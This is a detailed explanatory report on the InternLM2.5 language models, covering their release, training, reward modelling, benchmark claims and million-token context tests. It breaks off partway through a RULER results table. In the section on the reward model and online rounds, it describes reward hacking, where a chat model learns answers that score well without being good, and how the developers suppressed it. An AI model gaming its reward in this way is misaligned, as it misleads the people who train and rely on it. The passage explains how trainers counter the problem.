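# InternLM2.5: Reasoning, Million-Token Context and Tool Use

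## What was released and how to choose among the models

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, released the InternLM2.5 series of large language models in July and August 2024. A large language model reads text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. The InternLM2.5 models are labelled 1.8B, 7B and 20B after their approximate parameter counts in billions. They are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them under a licence.

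The laboratory's three partners were the AI company SenseTime, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Fudan University. The same four organizations had released the previous generation, InternLM2, in January 2024, as Liu reported in *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM* (2024).

One of the three advances the InternLM team advertised was better reasoning, above all in mathematics. In the model card, the documentation that accompanies a released model, the team claims "state-of-the-art performance on Math reasoning" for every size. It compares the smallest model with MiniCPM-2 and Qwen2-1.5B, the 7B with Llama 3 and Gemma2-9B, and the largest with Llama 3 and Gemma2-27B. The Chinese launch text, which 猴君 reposted as *书生·浦语2.5开源,推理能力再创新标杆*, also puts the 7B model ahead of Llama3-70B, a model ten times its size, on some measures. The team claims a 20% gain in reasoning over InternLM2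 on the 7B base model's card, but doesn't explain which tests that figure averages.

According to the launch text, the context window, the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once, grew from 200,000 tokens in InternLM2 to a million in InternLM2.5, or about 1.2 million Chinese characters. The team calls the model "nearly perfect" at the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must retrieve one fact hidden in a long irrelevant text. It also claims leading results on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks.

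The last claim was about tools, which are outside programs, such as search engines, that a model can call. The team writes that InternLM2.5 can gather information from more than 100 web pages with the help of a separate program called MindSearch. They also report that the models have become better at following instructions, picking the right tool and reflecting on the results.

The team repeats the claims about mathematics and tools for the 1.8B and 20B models, but not the claim about a million tokens. The 7B base model's card lists a million-token window as a feature, which could mislead a hasty reader, because the team offers only one model for input of that length, InternLM2.5-7B-Chat-1M (hereafter "the 1M variant").

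### The seven models

Each size comes as a base model and a chat model. The base model has only been through pre-training, the first stage of training, where it learns to predict text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. The chat model is the base model after further training to follow instructions.

| Size | Models | Release in 2024 | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
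| 1.8B | InternLM2.5-1.8B (base), InternLM2.5-1.8B-Chat | 1 or 5 August | Narrow tasks on weak hardware |
| 7B | InternLM2.5-7B (base), InternLM2.5-7B-Chat | 3 July | General use and research on one graphics card |
| 7B | InternLM2.5-7B-Chat-1M | 3 July | Very long documents |
| 20B | InternLM2.5-20B (base), InternLM2.5-20B-Chat | 1 or 5 August | Harder tasks, where memory allows |

The InternLM team gives two release dates for the 1.8B and 20B models. The news list in its code repository gives 1 August, while the model tables there and in the model card list 5 August.

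The team gives little advice on choosing a model. It describes the 7B models as efficient for research and applications and the 20B models as more powerful and fit for "more complex scenarios". It says nothing comparable about the 1.8B size, though it had promoted the InternLM2 model of that size as cheaper to deploy. It recommends the base models for "most applications" and the chat models for "downstream applications", which barely distinguishes them. In practice, the chat models are the better choice for anything that involves giving instructions, and the base models are mainly for people who want to do their own further training.

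In many cases, the choice will depend on available memory. At half precision, a common setting for running models, each parameter takes two bytes. The 7B model has 7.74 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 15.5 GB, compared with roughly 40 GB for the 20B and under 4 GB for the 1.8B. Users of the Transformers library have to request half precision explicitly, or the 7B model loads at full precision and takes twice as much memory. Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The team reports that the 7B model needs nearly 8 GB of graphics memory at four bits per parameter. For the 20B chat model, InternLM publishes compressed files for llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. The smallest of these use a little over five bits per parameter, which should bring the weights down to around 14 GB.

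For inputs of normal length, the ordinary 7B chat model is a safer default than the 1M variant. The team states that the 1M variant performs as well, but the model card has no separate scores for it on the standard tests, and it needs four data-centre graphics cards to run at full length.

### What the makers disclosed about training

Shanghai AI Laboratory appears never to have published a technical report on InternLM2.5. In the repository and on the base model's card, the team asks users to cite the report on the previous generation, *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, March 2024). Most of what outsiders know about InternLM2.5's design comes from that report.

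The team discloses too little about 2.5 for outsiders to reproduce its training. It says that it kept the InternLM2 architecture, trained on "a large amount of synthetic data" (text written by models), and continuously used InternLM models to develop the next version, a loop it calls a "capability flywheel". This most likely means that earlier models wrote training text and helped filter it, but the team does not spell this out. It also gives no amount or share for the synthetic data, though it mentions adding some to the 256,000-token texts behind the 1M variant.

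The architecture is better documented. Cai and colleagues kept InternLM2 close to the design of Meta's LLaMA models so that existing software would work with it. InternLM2 uses grouped-query attention, which saves memory on long inputs. To produce each new token, the model compares it with all the earlier ones, and to avoid repeating work it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. This store, the KV cache, grows in proportion to the length of the input. In grouped-query attention, several of the parallel comparison units, called query heads, share one set of keys and values. The 7B model has 32 query heads in each of its 32 layers but only 8 sets of keys and values per layer, so its cache is a quarter of the size it would otherwise be. The cache is reduced to a sixth of the size in the 20B model and to half in the 1.8B model. The team kept the same architecture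 for InternLM2.5, so these proportions should still hold.

Cai and colleagues pre-trained InternLM2 on 2.0 to 2.6 trillion tokens, depending on the model. For about 90% of the training steps, they used texts of at most 4,096 tokens. For another 9% or so, they mixed in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, keeping half of the data short. They finished with 24 billion tokens, about two thirds of them from science and engineering material, to strengthen reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. Though small, this last phase raised the 7B base model's score on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination from 40.7 to 58.6.

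Something similar probably happened in 2.5. The team says it further pre-trained its base models on general data and a "domain-enhanced corpus", and Cai and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for InternLM2's final phase. If so, synthetic mathematics in that phase would be a natural explanation for the better mathematics scores, though the team has not confirmed it.

### The reward model and the online rounds

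To turn the base models into chat models, the team first applied supervised fine-tuning, or training on example instructions with good answers. Cai and colleagues used 10 million such examples for InternLM2. The team then applied online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The reward model then scores the chat model's answers, and training shifts the chat model towards answers that score well.

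Cai and colleagues describe two difficulties with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The first is that people want different things from an answer, and these can conflict. For example, the most helpful reply to a question may also be harmful. Meta handled this in Llama 2 by training separate reward models, which takes more computation. The InternLM2 team instead trained a single conditional reward model. Before scoring an answer, it receives a written instruction that depends on the type of request, so it can judge poems and code by different standards. The chat model never sees that instruction.

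The reward model learned from up to 2.4 million pairs of answers, many of them easy to judge. To keep the easy pairs from dominating, the team changed the usual training loss to

$$L_{\text{ranking}} = -\left(1 - 2\max\left(0,\; P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^{2}\log P$$

where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people actually preferred. It depends only on the gap between the scores of the two answers. When the model is undecided or wrong, $P$ is at most ½, the bracket equals 1 and the pair counts in full. When the model is already 90% sure of the right answer, the bracket is 0.2, its square is 0.04, and the pair counts for only 4% of its normal loss. An extra penalty keeps the scores between −5 and 5, so that the team did not have to retune the next stage for every new reward model.

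The other difficulty is reward hacking, where the chat model learns to produce answers that score well without being good. This is more likely with a fixed reward model, because the chat model trains against the same weaknesses for a long time. Cai and colleagues therefore ran three rounds of training and updated the reward model along the way. After each round, they looked for new forms of reward hacking and paired answers from early in the round with answers from late in it, when the hacking was established. They report that about 20 to 100 such pairs were enough to largely suppress a given form. In addition to these quick fixes, professional annotators compared answers from models at several stages of training. This improved the reward model more broadly, but it was slow, and a round could start before the newest answers had been labeled.

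RLHF made little difference to exam results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, InternLM2's 7B chat model scored 63.8 before RLHF and 63.7 after it.

Applying these details to InternLM2.5 is a reasonable inference. The team confirms that the 2.5 chat models went through supervised fine-tuning and online RLHF. On 19 July 2024, between the two launches, it also released reward models in the same three sizes. They were trained on 2.4 million preference samples, the same figure as in the older report, and the team noted that it had used them in training "our chat models". It is not known which generation of chat models the team meant or how many rounds 2.5 went through.

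### Safety, licence and successors

The release includes a safety disclaimer but no safety test results, such as how often the models refuse dangerous requests or how easily a user can talk them out of refusing. The team writes that it tried during training to ensure safe output and to encourage text that meets ethical and legal requirements. It warns that the models may still produce biased, discriminatory or harmful content, asks users not to spread such content, and declines responsibility for the consequences if they do. The evaluations it lists for 2.5 cover standard benchmarks, long context, data contamination, agents (models that call tools in a loop) and subjective quality.

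The InternLM2 report describes some of the safety efforts. Cai and colleagues screened their web data against about 13 million blocked domains and a list of 36,289 words, then ran two classifiers over the remainder, one for toxic text and one for pornography. They also screened the fine-tuning examples for harmlessness. Knowing how the older models' training data was filtered is a poor substitute for testing the newer models' outputs. Anyone who deploys InternLM2.5 publicly will have to do that testing themselves.

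The code is under Apache-2.0, a permissive open-source licence. The weights are free for academic research and, on application, for commercial use. The English wording, under which the weights "also allow free commercial usage", leaves some doubt about whether a company has to apply. The Chinese text on the base model's card is clearer that companies can apply for a free commercial licence, through a form that the team links to.

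Shanghai AI Laboratory followed the series in January 2025 with InternLM3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 4 trillion tokens, according to CSDN's *上海人工智能实验室:书生·浦语大模型升级*. Its next main line, of scientific models, began in July 2025 with *Intern-S1*, which the laboratory built on Alibaba's Qwen3. The one-trillion-parameter Intern-S1-Pro came out on 4 February 2026, as Shanghai Municipal Government reported in *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). By September, developers could download Intern-S2, which 赵 described in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* (2026) as one of the leading open models.

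## Checking the reasoning scores against Llama 3 and Qwen2

The InternLM team measured nearly all of its reasoning scores with OpenCompass, an open-source evaluation toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also develops InternLM. The test settings are public, so anyone can rerun the tests, but the laboratory chose which tests and rival models to report.

The tables for the 7B models cover six tests:

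- MATH consists of competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. Its test set has 5,000 questions, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*.
- GSM8K consists of school word problems that take several steps of simple arithmetic.
- GPQA has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a collection of puzzles that earlier models found difficult, such as logical deduction and keeping track of shuffled objects.
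- MMLU, the multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, mostly measures knowledge.
- CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, with many questions specific to China.

All scores are percentages. In a few-shot test, the prompt shows the model some solved examples before the real question. A 4-shot test has four examples and a 0-shot test has none. In chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, the model writes out its working before it answers, which helps a lot in mathematics.

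### The 7B chat model

InternLM compares the 7B chat model with five others of similar size: Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen2, and two more Chinese models, Yi-1.5 and GLM-4. The models wrote out their working on MATH, GSM8K and BBH. The prompts included three solved examples for BBH, five each for MMLU and CMMLU, and none for the other tests.

| Chat model | MATH | GSM8K | GPQA | BBH | MMLU | CMMLU |
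|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-7B | 60.1 | 86.0 | 38.4 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 48.6 | 82.9 | 38.4 | 65.0 | 70.8 | 80.9 |
| Gemma2-9B | 46.9 | 88.9 | 33.8 | 68.2 | 70.9 | 60.3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 51.1 | 80.1 | 37.9 | 69.6 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 51.1 | 85.3 | 36.9 | 69.6 | 71.4 | 74.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 27.9 | 72.9 | 26.1 | 54.4 | 68.4 | 53.3 |

InternLM2.5 leads the next best models on MATH by 9 points and Qwen2 by 11.5. With 5,000 questions, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about two points. The other tests are much closer. Gemma 2 leads on GSM8K, Qwen2 leads on CMMLU, and Qwen2 ties with InternLM2.5 on GPQA. Despite the tie, the team bolds only its own GPQA score, and it does the same with two ties in the base-model table.

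The table also probably contains an error. Yi-1.5 and GLM-4 come from different companies, yet they have identical scores on MATH, BBH and CMMLU. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match to the decimal on three tests out of six, so somebody probably copied one model's figures into the other's column. This hardly matters for MATH, because GLM-4 scored 53.2 and Yi-1.5 scored 52.8 when OpenCompass later tested both on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems. The BBH figure is harder to trust, because both models scored only about 52 on BBH in the later tests, against 72.8 for InternLM2.5, although the prompts may have changed in between.

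Gemma 2's BBH score also calls for some caution. The team copied it from Google's paper instead of running the test, so the prompts may differ from those used for the other models.

### The missing Qwen2 base model

The InternLM2.5 team's table for the 7B base models includes Llama 3 and Yi-1.5 but not Qwen2, even though the team tested Qwen2's chat version. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides the missing scores. It also reports scores for Llama 3's base model, so comparing the two sets of Llama 3 scores can show how far the teams' methods differ.

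| Test | InternLM2.5-7B in InternLM | Qwen2-7B in Yang and colleagues | Llama3-8B in InternLM | Llama3-8B in Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 34.0 | 44.2 | 16.4 | 20.5 |
| GSM8K | 74.8 | 79.9 | 54.3 | 56.0 |
| GPQA | 31.3 | 31.8 | 31.3 | 25.8 |
| BBH | 70.1 | 62.6 | 59.7 | 57.7 |
| MMLU | 71.6 | 70.3 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| CMMLU | 79.1 | 83.9 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

Qwen2 leads InternLM2.5 by 10 points on MATH and 5 on GSM8K. The same Llama 3 model scored 4 points higher on MATH in Alibaba's tests than in the laboratory's, so differences in method may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Alibaba's later *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives Qwen2-7B almost the same scores, 43.5 on MATH and 80.2 on GSM8K. InternLM2.5 keeps a clear lead on BBH. On GPQA, the two teams' scores for Llama 3 differ by more than 5 points, so the half-point difference between Qwen2 and InternLM2.5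 is too small to be meaningful.

When Qwen2 is included, the claim of state-of-the-art mathematics is false for the 7B base model, though it was true for the chat model in July 2024. Fine-tuning most likely explains the difference, since InternLM2.5's score on MATH rises by 26 points from the base model to the chat model and Qwen2's by only about 4. This comparison is rough because the base models were given four solved examples and the chat models none. Still, anyone planning to fine-tune a base model for mathematics had good reason to start from Qwen2.

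### The 1.8B and 20B models

The smallest chat model has an even bigger lead on MATH, with 40.2 against 21.4 for Qwen2-1.5B and 15.5 for MiniCPM-2. It scores lower than Qwen2-1.5B on knowledge, though, with 50.7 against 55.7 on MMLU and 62.2 against 65.2 on CMMLU. The base model scores 27.28 on MATH, up from 9.42 in the InternLM2 generation.

The largest InternLM2.5 base model, at 20B parameters, scored 48 on MATH, up from InternLM2's 32.66. According to InternLM's model card, the 20B chat model scored 64.7 on MATH, compared with 50.1 for Google's larger Gemma2-27B, but was slightly behind it on MMLU (73.5 to 75.0).

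The 20B chat model's advantage over the 7B is smaller than its size might suggest. It scores 4.6 points higher on MATH and less than one point higher on MMLU, but needs more than twice the memory. On GPQA it scores lower, with 33.3 to the 7B's 38.4. These scores fit a set of 198 questions, which would make the gap ten questions, and chance could easily explain that. Among the base models, the 20B scores higher on GPQA, with 37.88 to the 7B's 31.3.

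### The 20% gain and the comparison with Llama3-70B

The claimed 20% gain in reasoning may come from the scores on the 7B base model's card, which lists InternLM2's results beside the new ones. The average relative gain across the six tests is almost exactly 20%. If the figure was calculated this way, it depends heavily on MATH, where the score rose from 20.2 to 34.0, a relative gain of 68%. Without MATH, the average falls to about 10%. The average would also include MMLU and CMMLU, which mainly test knowledge. The six scores rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points.

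According to the launch text that 猴君 reposted, the score on MATH improved by 100%, to 60%, which is on par with the November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. This score is for the chat model. The claims of 20% and 100% can both be true because they describe different models and different sets of tests.

The same text claims that the 7B model beats Llama3-70B "in some dimensions" but doesn't name them. Yang and colleagues measured the 70B chat model at 50.4 on MATH, about 10 points below InternLM2.5's 60.1. On their other figures the larger model scores higher, with 93.0 to 86.0 on GSM8K, 82.0 to 72.8 on MMLU and 41.9 to 38.4 on GPQA. Chinese knowledge is probably another dimension where InternLM2.5 leads, as Llama 3's 70B base model scored only 67.2 on CMMLU, against 79.1 for InternLM2.5's 7B base model. The claim is therefore fair for competition mathematics and Chinese, but not as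 a general comparison of the two models.

### Scores from outside the laboratory

The main independent source is the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the model-hosting company Hugging Face ran for open-weight models. *Adding Evaluation Results*, by the company's automated account leaderboard-pr-bot, gives the 7B chat model 8.31 on mathematics, far below the 60.1 the laboratory had reported. The commit history at InternLM's repository dates the entry to 3 July 2024, the day of the release.

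Part of the gap arises because the leaderboard used only the 1,324 problems at Level 5, the hardest in MATH. The rest has much to do with how the leaderboard graded the answers. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), a model had to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct," a format shown in a few solved examples in the prompt. If a model phrased its conclusion differently, the grading program found no answer and marked the response wrong. The program also failed on many answers in the right format, such as intervals, matrices and percentages.

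This affected other models too. In ChuckMcSneed's *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a user asked about a strangely low score, and the leaderboard's staff confirmed that they did not count correct answers in the wrong format. In February 2025, Hugging Face re-scored all 3,751 models with a better program. The average score rose by 4.66 points, Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. InternLM2.5's score of 8.31 dates from before this re-scoring, so it is best treated as a lower bound.

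InternLM2.5 may have been especially prone to the problem. It scored 61.4 on the leaderboard's version of IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. OpenCompass later scored it at 57.3, compared with 72.5 for Gemma2-9B. Software that expects a strict format may therefore reject some of InternLM2.5's correct answers.

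The leaderboard's GPQA score of 10.63 also looks worse than it is, because Hugging Face rescaled multiple-choice results so that random guessing counted as zero. Before rescaling, the score was about 33%, still below the laboratory's 38.4. OpenCompass's own later test result was lower still, at 26.8, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The tie with Qwen2 on GPQA is therefore weak evidence of scientific reasoning.

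Some outside evidence is more favourable. In *Please add InternLM2.5-20B-Chat and InternLM2.5-7B-Chat to Leaderboard*, the Hugging Face user vansin wrote that the 7B chat model ranked first among models under 12 billion parameters. That was probably true for a time, but the ranking averaged scores from six tests, including the faulty mathematics scores.

A tutorial in 猴君's post reran GSM8K on the 7B chat model with different software, an evaluation tool from the model-sharing platform ModelScope. The score was 81.7, which is 4.3 points below the laboratory's 86.0. That gap is larger than InternLM2.5's reported 3.1-point lead over Qwen2 on the same test, so small leads in the laboratory's table could easily vanish under another set of prompts.

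The lead on MATH is too large for that to be likely, although the best evidence for the lead still comes from OpenCompass. One sign that OpenCompass scores rival models fairly is that its MATH-500 result for Qwen2.5-7B, 76.6, is slightly higher than the 75.5 Alibaba reported on the full MATH test.

### Could the model have seen the questions?

MATH and GSM8K have been public since 2021, so their questions may be in the training text. Such contamination can raise a model's score without improving its ability. No outside contamination test appears to cover InternLM2.5, and the laboratory's score tables include no contamination figures.

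The nearest evidence concerns the previous generation, InternLM2. *ConStat* (2024) compares a model's score on a benchmark with its scores on reworded copies of the questions and on different questions of the same kind, using other models as a reference for how much harder the new questions are. A model that has memorised particular questions should do worse than expected on the reworded copies. None of the four InternLM2 models did significantly worse than expected on them.

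The comparison with different questions was less reassuring. On GSM8K, it put the inflation at 20% for InternLM2-7B and 40% for a version that the team had specialised in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that small models cannot solve such problems in one go, and the developers had trained these ones to work step by step. On this account, the models had become good at GSM8K's type of problem without necessarily having seen its questions.

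Similarly, if InternLM2.5's synthetic training data included many problems in the style of MATH, its MATH score would rise more than its general mathematical ability, even with no leaked questions. Overlap between test questions and training text doesn't necessarily raise a score. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta searched its training data for sequences of eight tokens that also occurred in test questions. With a loose threshold, it found a lot of overlap with MATH but no gain in the score.

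AIME, a harder American contest for strong high-school students, was too difficult to tell models of this size and period apart. In OpenCompass's tests, InternLM2.5 solved one of the 30 problems, Gemma2-9B solved none and Qwen2.5-7B solved two.

### How soon other models overtook it

InternLM2.5's lead in mathematics lasted about eleven weeks. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 on 19 September 2024, and its 7B chat model scored 75.5 on MATH and 91.6 on GSM8K, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*. InternLM2.5 had scored 60.1 and 86.0.

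OpenCompass' *CompassAcademic Leaderboard* uses a newer set of tests, including MATH-500, the "Diamond" selection of GPQA questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These are OpenCompass's scores for chat models of up to 9 billion parameters:

| Model | Release | MATH-500 | BBH | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 27 June 2024 | 50.4 | 63.2 | 30.8 | 50.4 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 3 July 2024 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 26.8 | 45.3 |
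| Llama3.1-8B | 23 July 2024 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 25.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 September 2024 | 76.6 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 20 January 2025 | 69.6 | 43.5 | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20 January 2025 | 87.4 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 44.0 |

Meta's update of Llama 3, released three weeks after InternLM2.5, still scored lower in mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, InternLM2.5 scored lower than Gemma 2, which had come out the week before it. InternLM2.5 still has the highest BBH score in the table.

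The last two models are small Qwen models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the written-out reasoning of its much larger R1. By January 2025, one with 1.5 billion parameters beat InternLM2.5-7B on MATH-500, though it scored far lower on every other benchmark in the table.

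## Running a million tokens and testing whether the model uses them

In July 2024, only a few open-weight models offered a million-token window. Accepting an input that long depends mostly on position encoding and memory. Using all of it is harder, and the InternLM team published much less evidence that InternLM2.5 can do this.

### Stretching the window beyond the training length

InternLM trained the 1M variant on natural-language texts of 256K (262,144) tokens. The team was concerned that such long texts are too alike, so it mixed in synthetic data to preserve the model's other abilities. A million tokens is about four times the stated training length, so the model has to extrapolate to inputs longer than those it was trained on.

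The main obstacle is how the model keeps track of word order. InternLM2.5 uses rotary position encoding. Before the model compares two tokens, it splits each token's query or key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The comparison then depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they stand in the text. Each head works with 128 numbers, which makes 64 pairs. Counting from zero, pair $i$ turns by

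$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/128}$$

radians per token, where $b$ is a constant called the base. The first pair turns by a whole radian at each step, which helps to tell neighbouring tokens apart. With the model's base of 50 million, the last pair turns by only about 0.4 degrees over 262,144 tokens. On longer inputs, the slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training, and the comparisons can go wrong.

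The team recommends running the model in LMDeploy, a program for serving language models. According to LMDeploy's *Context length extrapolation*, the program uses dynamic NTK scaling, a method named after the neural tangent kernel, the theory that inspired it. It raises the base when the input is longer than the training length, and it follows Hugging Face's implementation:

$$b' = b\left(\frac{sL}{L_0} - (s - 1)\right)^{d/(d-2)}$$

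Here $L$ is the length of the input, $L_0$ is 262,144, $d$ is the head size of 128, and $s$ is a scaling factor, which the team sets to 2.5. For 1,048,576 tokens, the bracket comes to 2.5 × 4 − 1.5 = 8.5, and the base rises to about 440 million. The slowest pair turns 8.5 times more slowly, and its angles, like those of the other slow pairs, stay within, or very close to, the range that occurred in training. The fastest pair doesn't change, so the model can still tell neighbouring tokens apart. The window grows fourfold, even though $s$ is 2.5.

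This adjustment needs no extra training. It also can't teach the model anything new, such as how to connect two facts 800,000 tokens apart, which no text of 256K tokens can demonstrate.

Other software may not offer the full window. InternLM warns on the model card that the Transformers library does not directly support a million tokens. The documentation for Xinference, a program for serving models, lists the context length as 262,144 tokens under both Transformers and vLLM, another serving program, on its page *internlm2.5-chat-1m*. Users of these programs can expect about a quarter of the advertised length unless they change the settings.

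### How much memory a million tokens takes

Most of the memory goes to the KV cache. For each token, every one of the 7B model's 32 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values, each consisting of 128 two-byte numbers. One token therefore needs

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes},$$

or 128 KiB, where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. The total for longer inputs follows by multiplication, with 15.5 GB added for the weights:

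| Input in tokens | KV cache | Cache and weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 4.3 GB | 19.8 GB |
| 65,536 | 8.6 GB | 24.1 GB |
| 131,072 | 17.2 GB | 32.7 GB |
| 262,144 | 34.4 GB | 49.9 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 137.4 GB | 152.9 GB |

Without grouped-query attention, the cache for a million tokens would take about 550 GB.

The model card specifies four 80 GB A100 graphics cards. Two would have 160 GB in total, leaving almost nothing for intermediate results. The team's recommended settings also limit the cache to 70% of the memory left after the weights are loaded. That is about 213 GB on four cards but only about 101 GB on two, which is too little. Three cards would have enough memory, but the model's attention heads don't divide evenly among them.

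At least one user of this kind of hardware, shi3z, reported in *1M inference error on A100 80GBx4 System* that LMDeploy ran out of memory while starting up, before it had received any input. The title mentions four cards, but the message mentions eight. The thread ends after an InternLM developer asked for the settings, so the cause may have been a wrong setting. LMDeploy's developers evidently got the model to run, because they report that a test with a million tokens took about 364 seconds per round on A100 cards. At that speed, a user would wait about six minutes for an answer, and again for each further question about the same text unless the software reuses the cache.

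The example command for the team's own document-chat demo sets a smaller window of 65,536 tokens. For long inputs, the team suggests a temperature of 0.05, which makes the model choose the most likely next token almost every time.

### The makers' needle test and LongBench

InternLM bases its claims for the 1M variant on the needle-in-a-haystack test, at lengths of up to a million tokens, and on LongBench's long-document tasks.

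The needle test is a reasonable first check, since a model that fails it can hardly do anything harder with a long text, but passing it proves little. The hidden sentence is usually unrelated to the surrounding text and shares several words with the question, so the model can find it by matching words. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, a benchmark from the chipmaker Nvidia, found that nearly all the models they tested passed the plain needle test but did much worse on slightly harder tasks at the same lengths.

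LMDeploy's million-token test is easier still. It hides a number in text that repeats the same five short sentences, beginning with "The grass is green", tens of thousands of times. The developers publish the code and the running time but not how often the model found the number.

LongBench has more realistic tasks, but Hsieh and colleagues put the average length of its texts at about 8,000 tokens, less than 1% of the million-token window. A good LongBench score is evidence that the model can handle a long article, and the ordinary 7B chat model could already take in texts of that length.

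On InternLM's Hugging Face page, a user called MLDataScientist asked the team to add results from RULER, which would have been a better test.

### NeedleBench at a million tokens

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed results at full length in *NeedleBench*. Several of them work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, so this isn't an independent check, but their results are much less flattering than "nearly perfect".

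The first version of the benchmark, from July 2024, has three main tasks: retrieving one hidden fact, retrieving several, and combining several to answer a question. Li and colleagues tested the million-token versions of InternLM2.5 and GLM-4-9B, a rival model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. InternLM2.5 scored 95.43 for retrieving one fact, 64.43 for retrieving several and 71.13 for combining several, averaged over input lengths from 20,000 to a million tokens.

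The results at individual lengths are more informative. In Chinese, the score for retrieving one fact falls from 100 on the shortest inputs to 88.31 as the length grows. This is still good, but a lawyer searching a contract archive would notice the misses.

From 580,000 tokens on, each model's English scores repeat exactly, most likely because the English filler ran out and all the longer tests used the same text. OpenCompass' *NeedleBench* page lists a single 1.97 MB file of English filler, a collection of essays by the programmer Paul Graham. At a little over four characters per token, that is less than half a million tokens. The six Chinese files total about 7 MB. If the loading program did not repeat the essays, the English results labelled as a million tokens describe inputs of about half that length, and only the Chinese results test the full window.

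Prompt wording can also distort a score. GLM-4's English score rose from 11.60 to 97.07 when Li and colleagues reworded the original prompt, with no change to the model's memory. The first score alone would have suggested that GLM-4 could barely read long English texts. A low score for InternLM2.5 could have a similarly trivial cause.

It is also strange that InternLM2.5 did better at reasoning over several facts than at retrieving them. One possible reason is that the facts in the reasoning task came from Wikipedia, a limitation Li and colleagues acknowledged, so a model may have learned the answers in training and not needed to find them in the text. The scoring also gave partial credit, which makes a middling score hard to interpret.

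### The revised test at 128K tokens

Li and colleagues fixed both problems in a revision from September 2025. They replaced the Wikipedia facts with invented family relationships. The text might say in one place that Anna is Ben's mother and in another that Ben is Carl's father, and the model must name Carl's oldest known ancestor. An answer now earns full marks or nothing. The scores below are percentages, averaged over inputs of up to 128K tokens.

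| Model | One fact | Several facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-7B-Chat-1M | 99.55 | 94.75 | 13.22 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 93.69 | 98.61 | 7.23 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 100.00 | 96.91 | 16.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.35 | 97.00 | 16.90 |
| InternLM3-8B | 99.38 | 97.45 | 29.64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.84 | 95.27 | 48.04 |

At these lengths, InternLM2.5 retrieves facts about as well as the other models. Its reasoning score is low but typical of small models from 2024. The drop from 71.13 to 13.22 does not show how much the Wikipedia facts helped, because the questions, the lengths and the scoring all changed at once.

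Another task in the revision suggests that the length of the text doesn't explain the low reasoning score. In the Ancestral Trace Challenge, every sentence states a family relationship that matters to the answer. InternLM2.5 answered 60% of the questions correctly with two relationships, 27.5% with four and 15% with eight, even though a prompt with eight relationships is only about 560 tokens long. The model therefore struggles to follow a chain of relationships even on a single page, and a longer window can't help with that. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 still got 65% right with 256 relationships.

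### RULER and the effective length of 4K

RULER is the best outside test of the 1M variant. Hsieh and colleagues built it from 13 tasks in four groups:

- In the retrieval tasks, the model has to find one or more hidden values, sometimes among decoys that look almost the same.
- Variable tracking requires it to follow a chain of assignments, such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and list every variable with the value 12345.
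- For aggregation, it has to pick out the most frequent words in a long list, which means taking the whole input into account.
- The question-answering tasks hide the paragraph with the answer among unrelated paragraphs.

The test uses 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths, from 4K to 128K tokens. It summarizes a model's scores as one figure, the effective length, which is the longest input at which the model still scores above 85.6%. That threshold is the score of Meta's older Llama 2 7B at 4K.

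The results table in the *RULER* code repository includes InternLM2.5 and several comparable models:

| Model | Claimed length | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Listed effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-7B | 1M | 88.1 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 75.5 | 68.9 | 4K |
| Llama3.1-8B | 128K | 95.5 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 32K |
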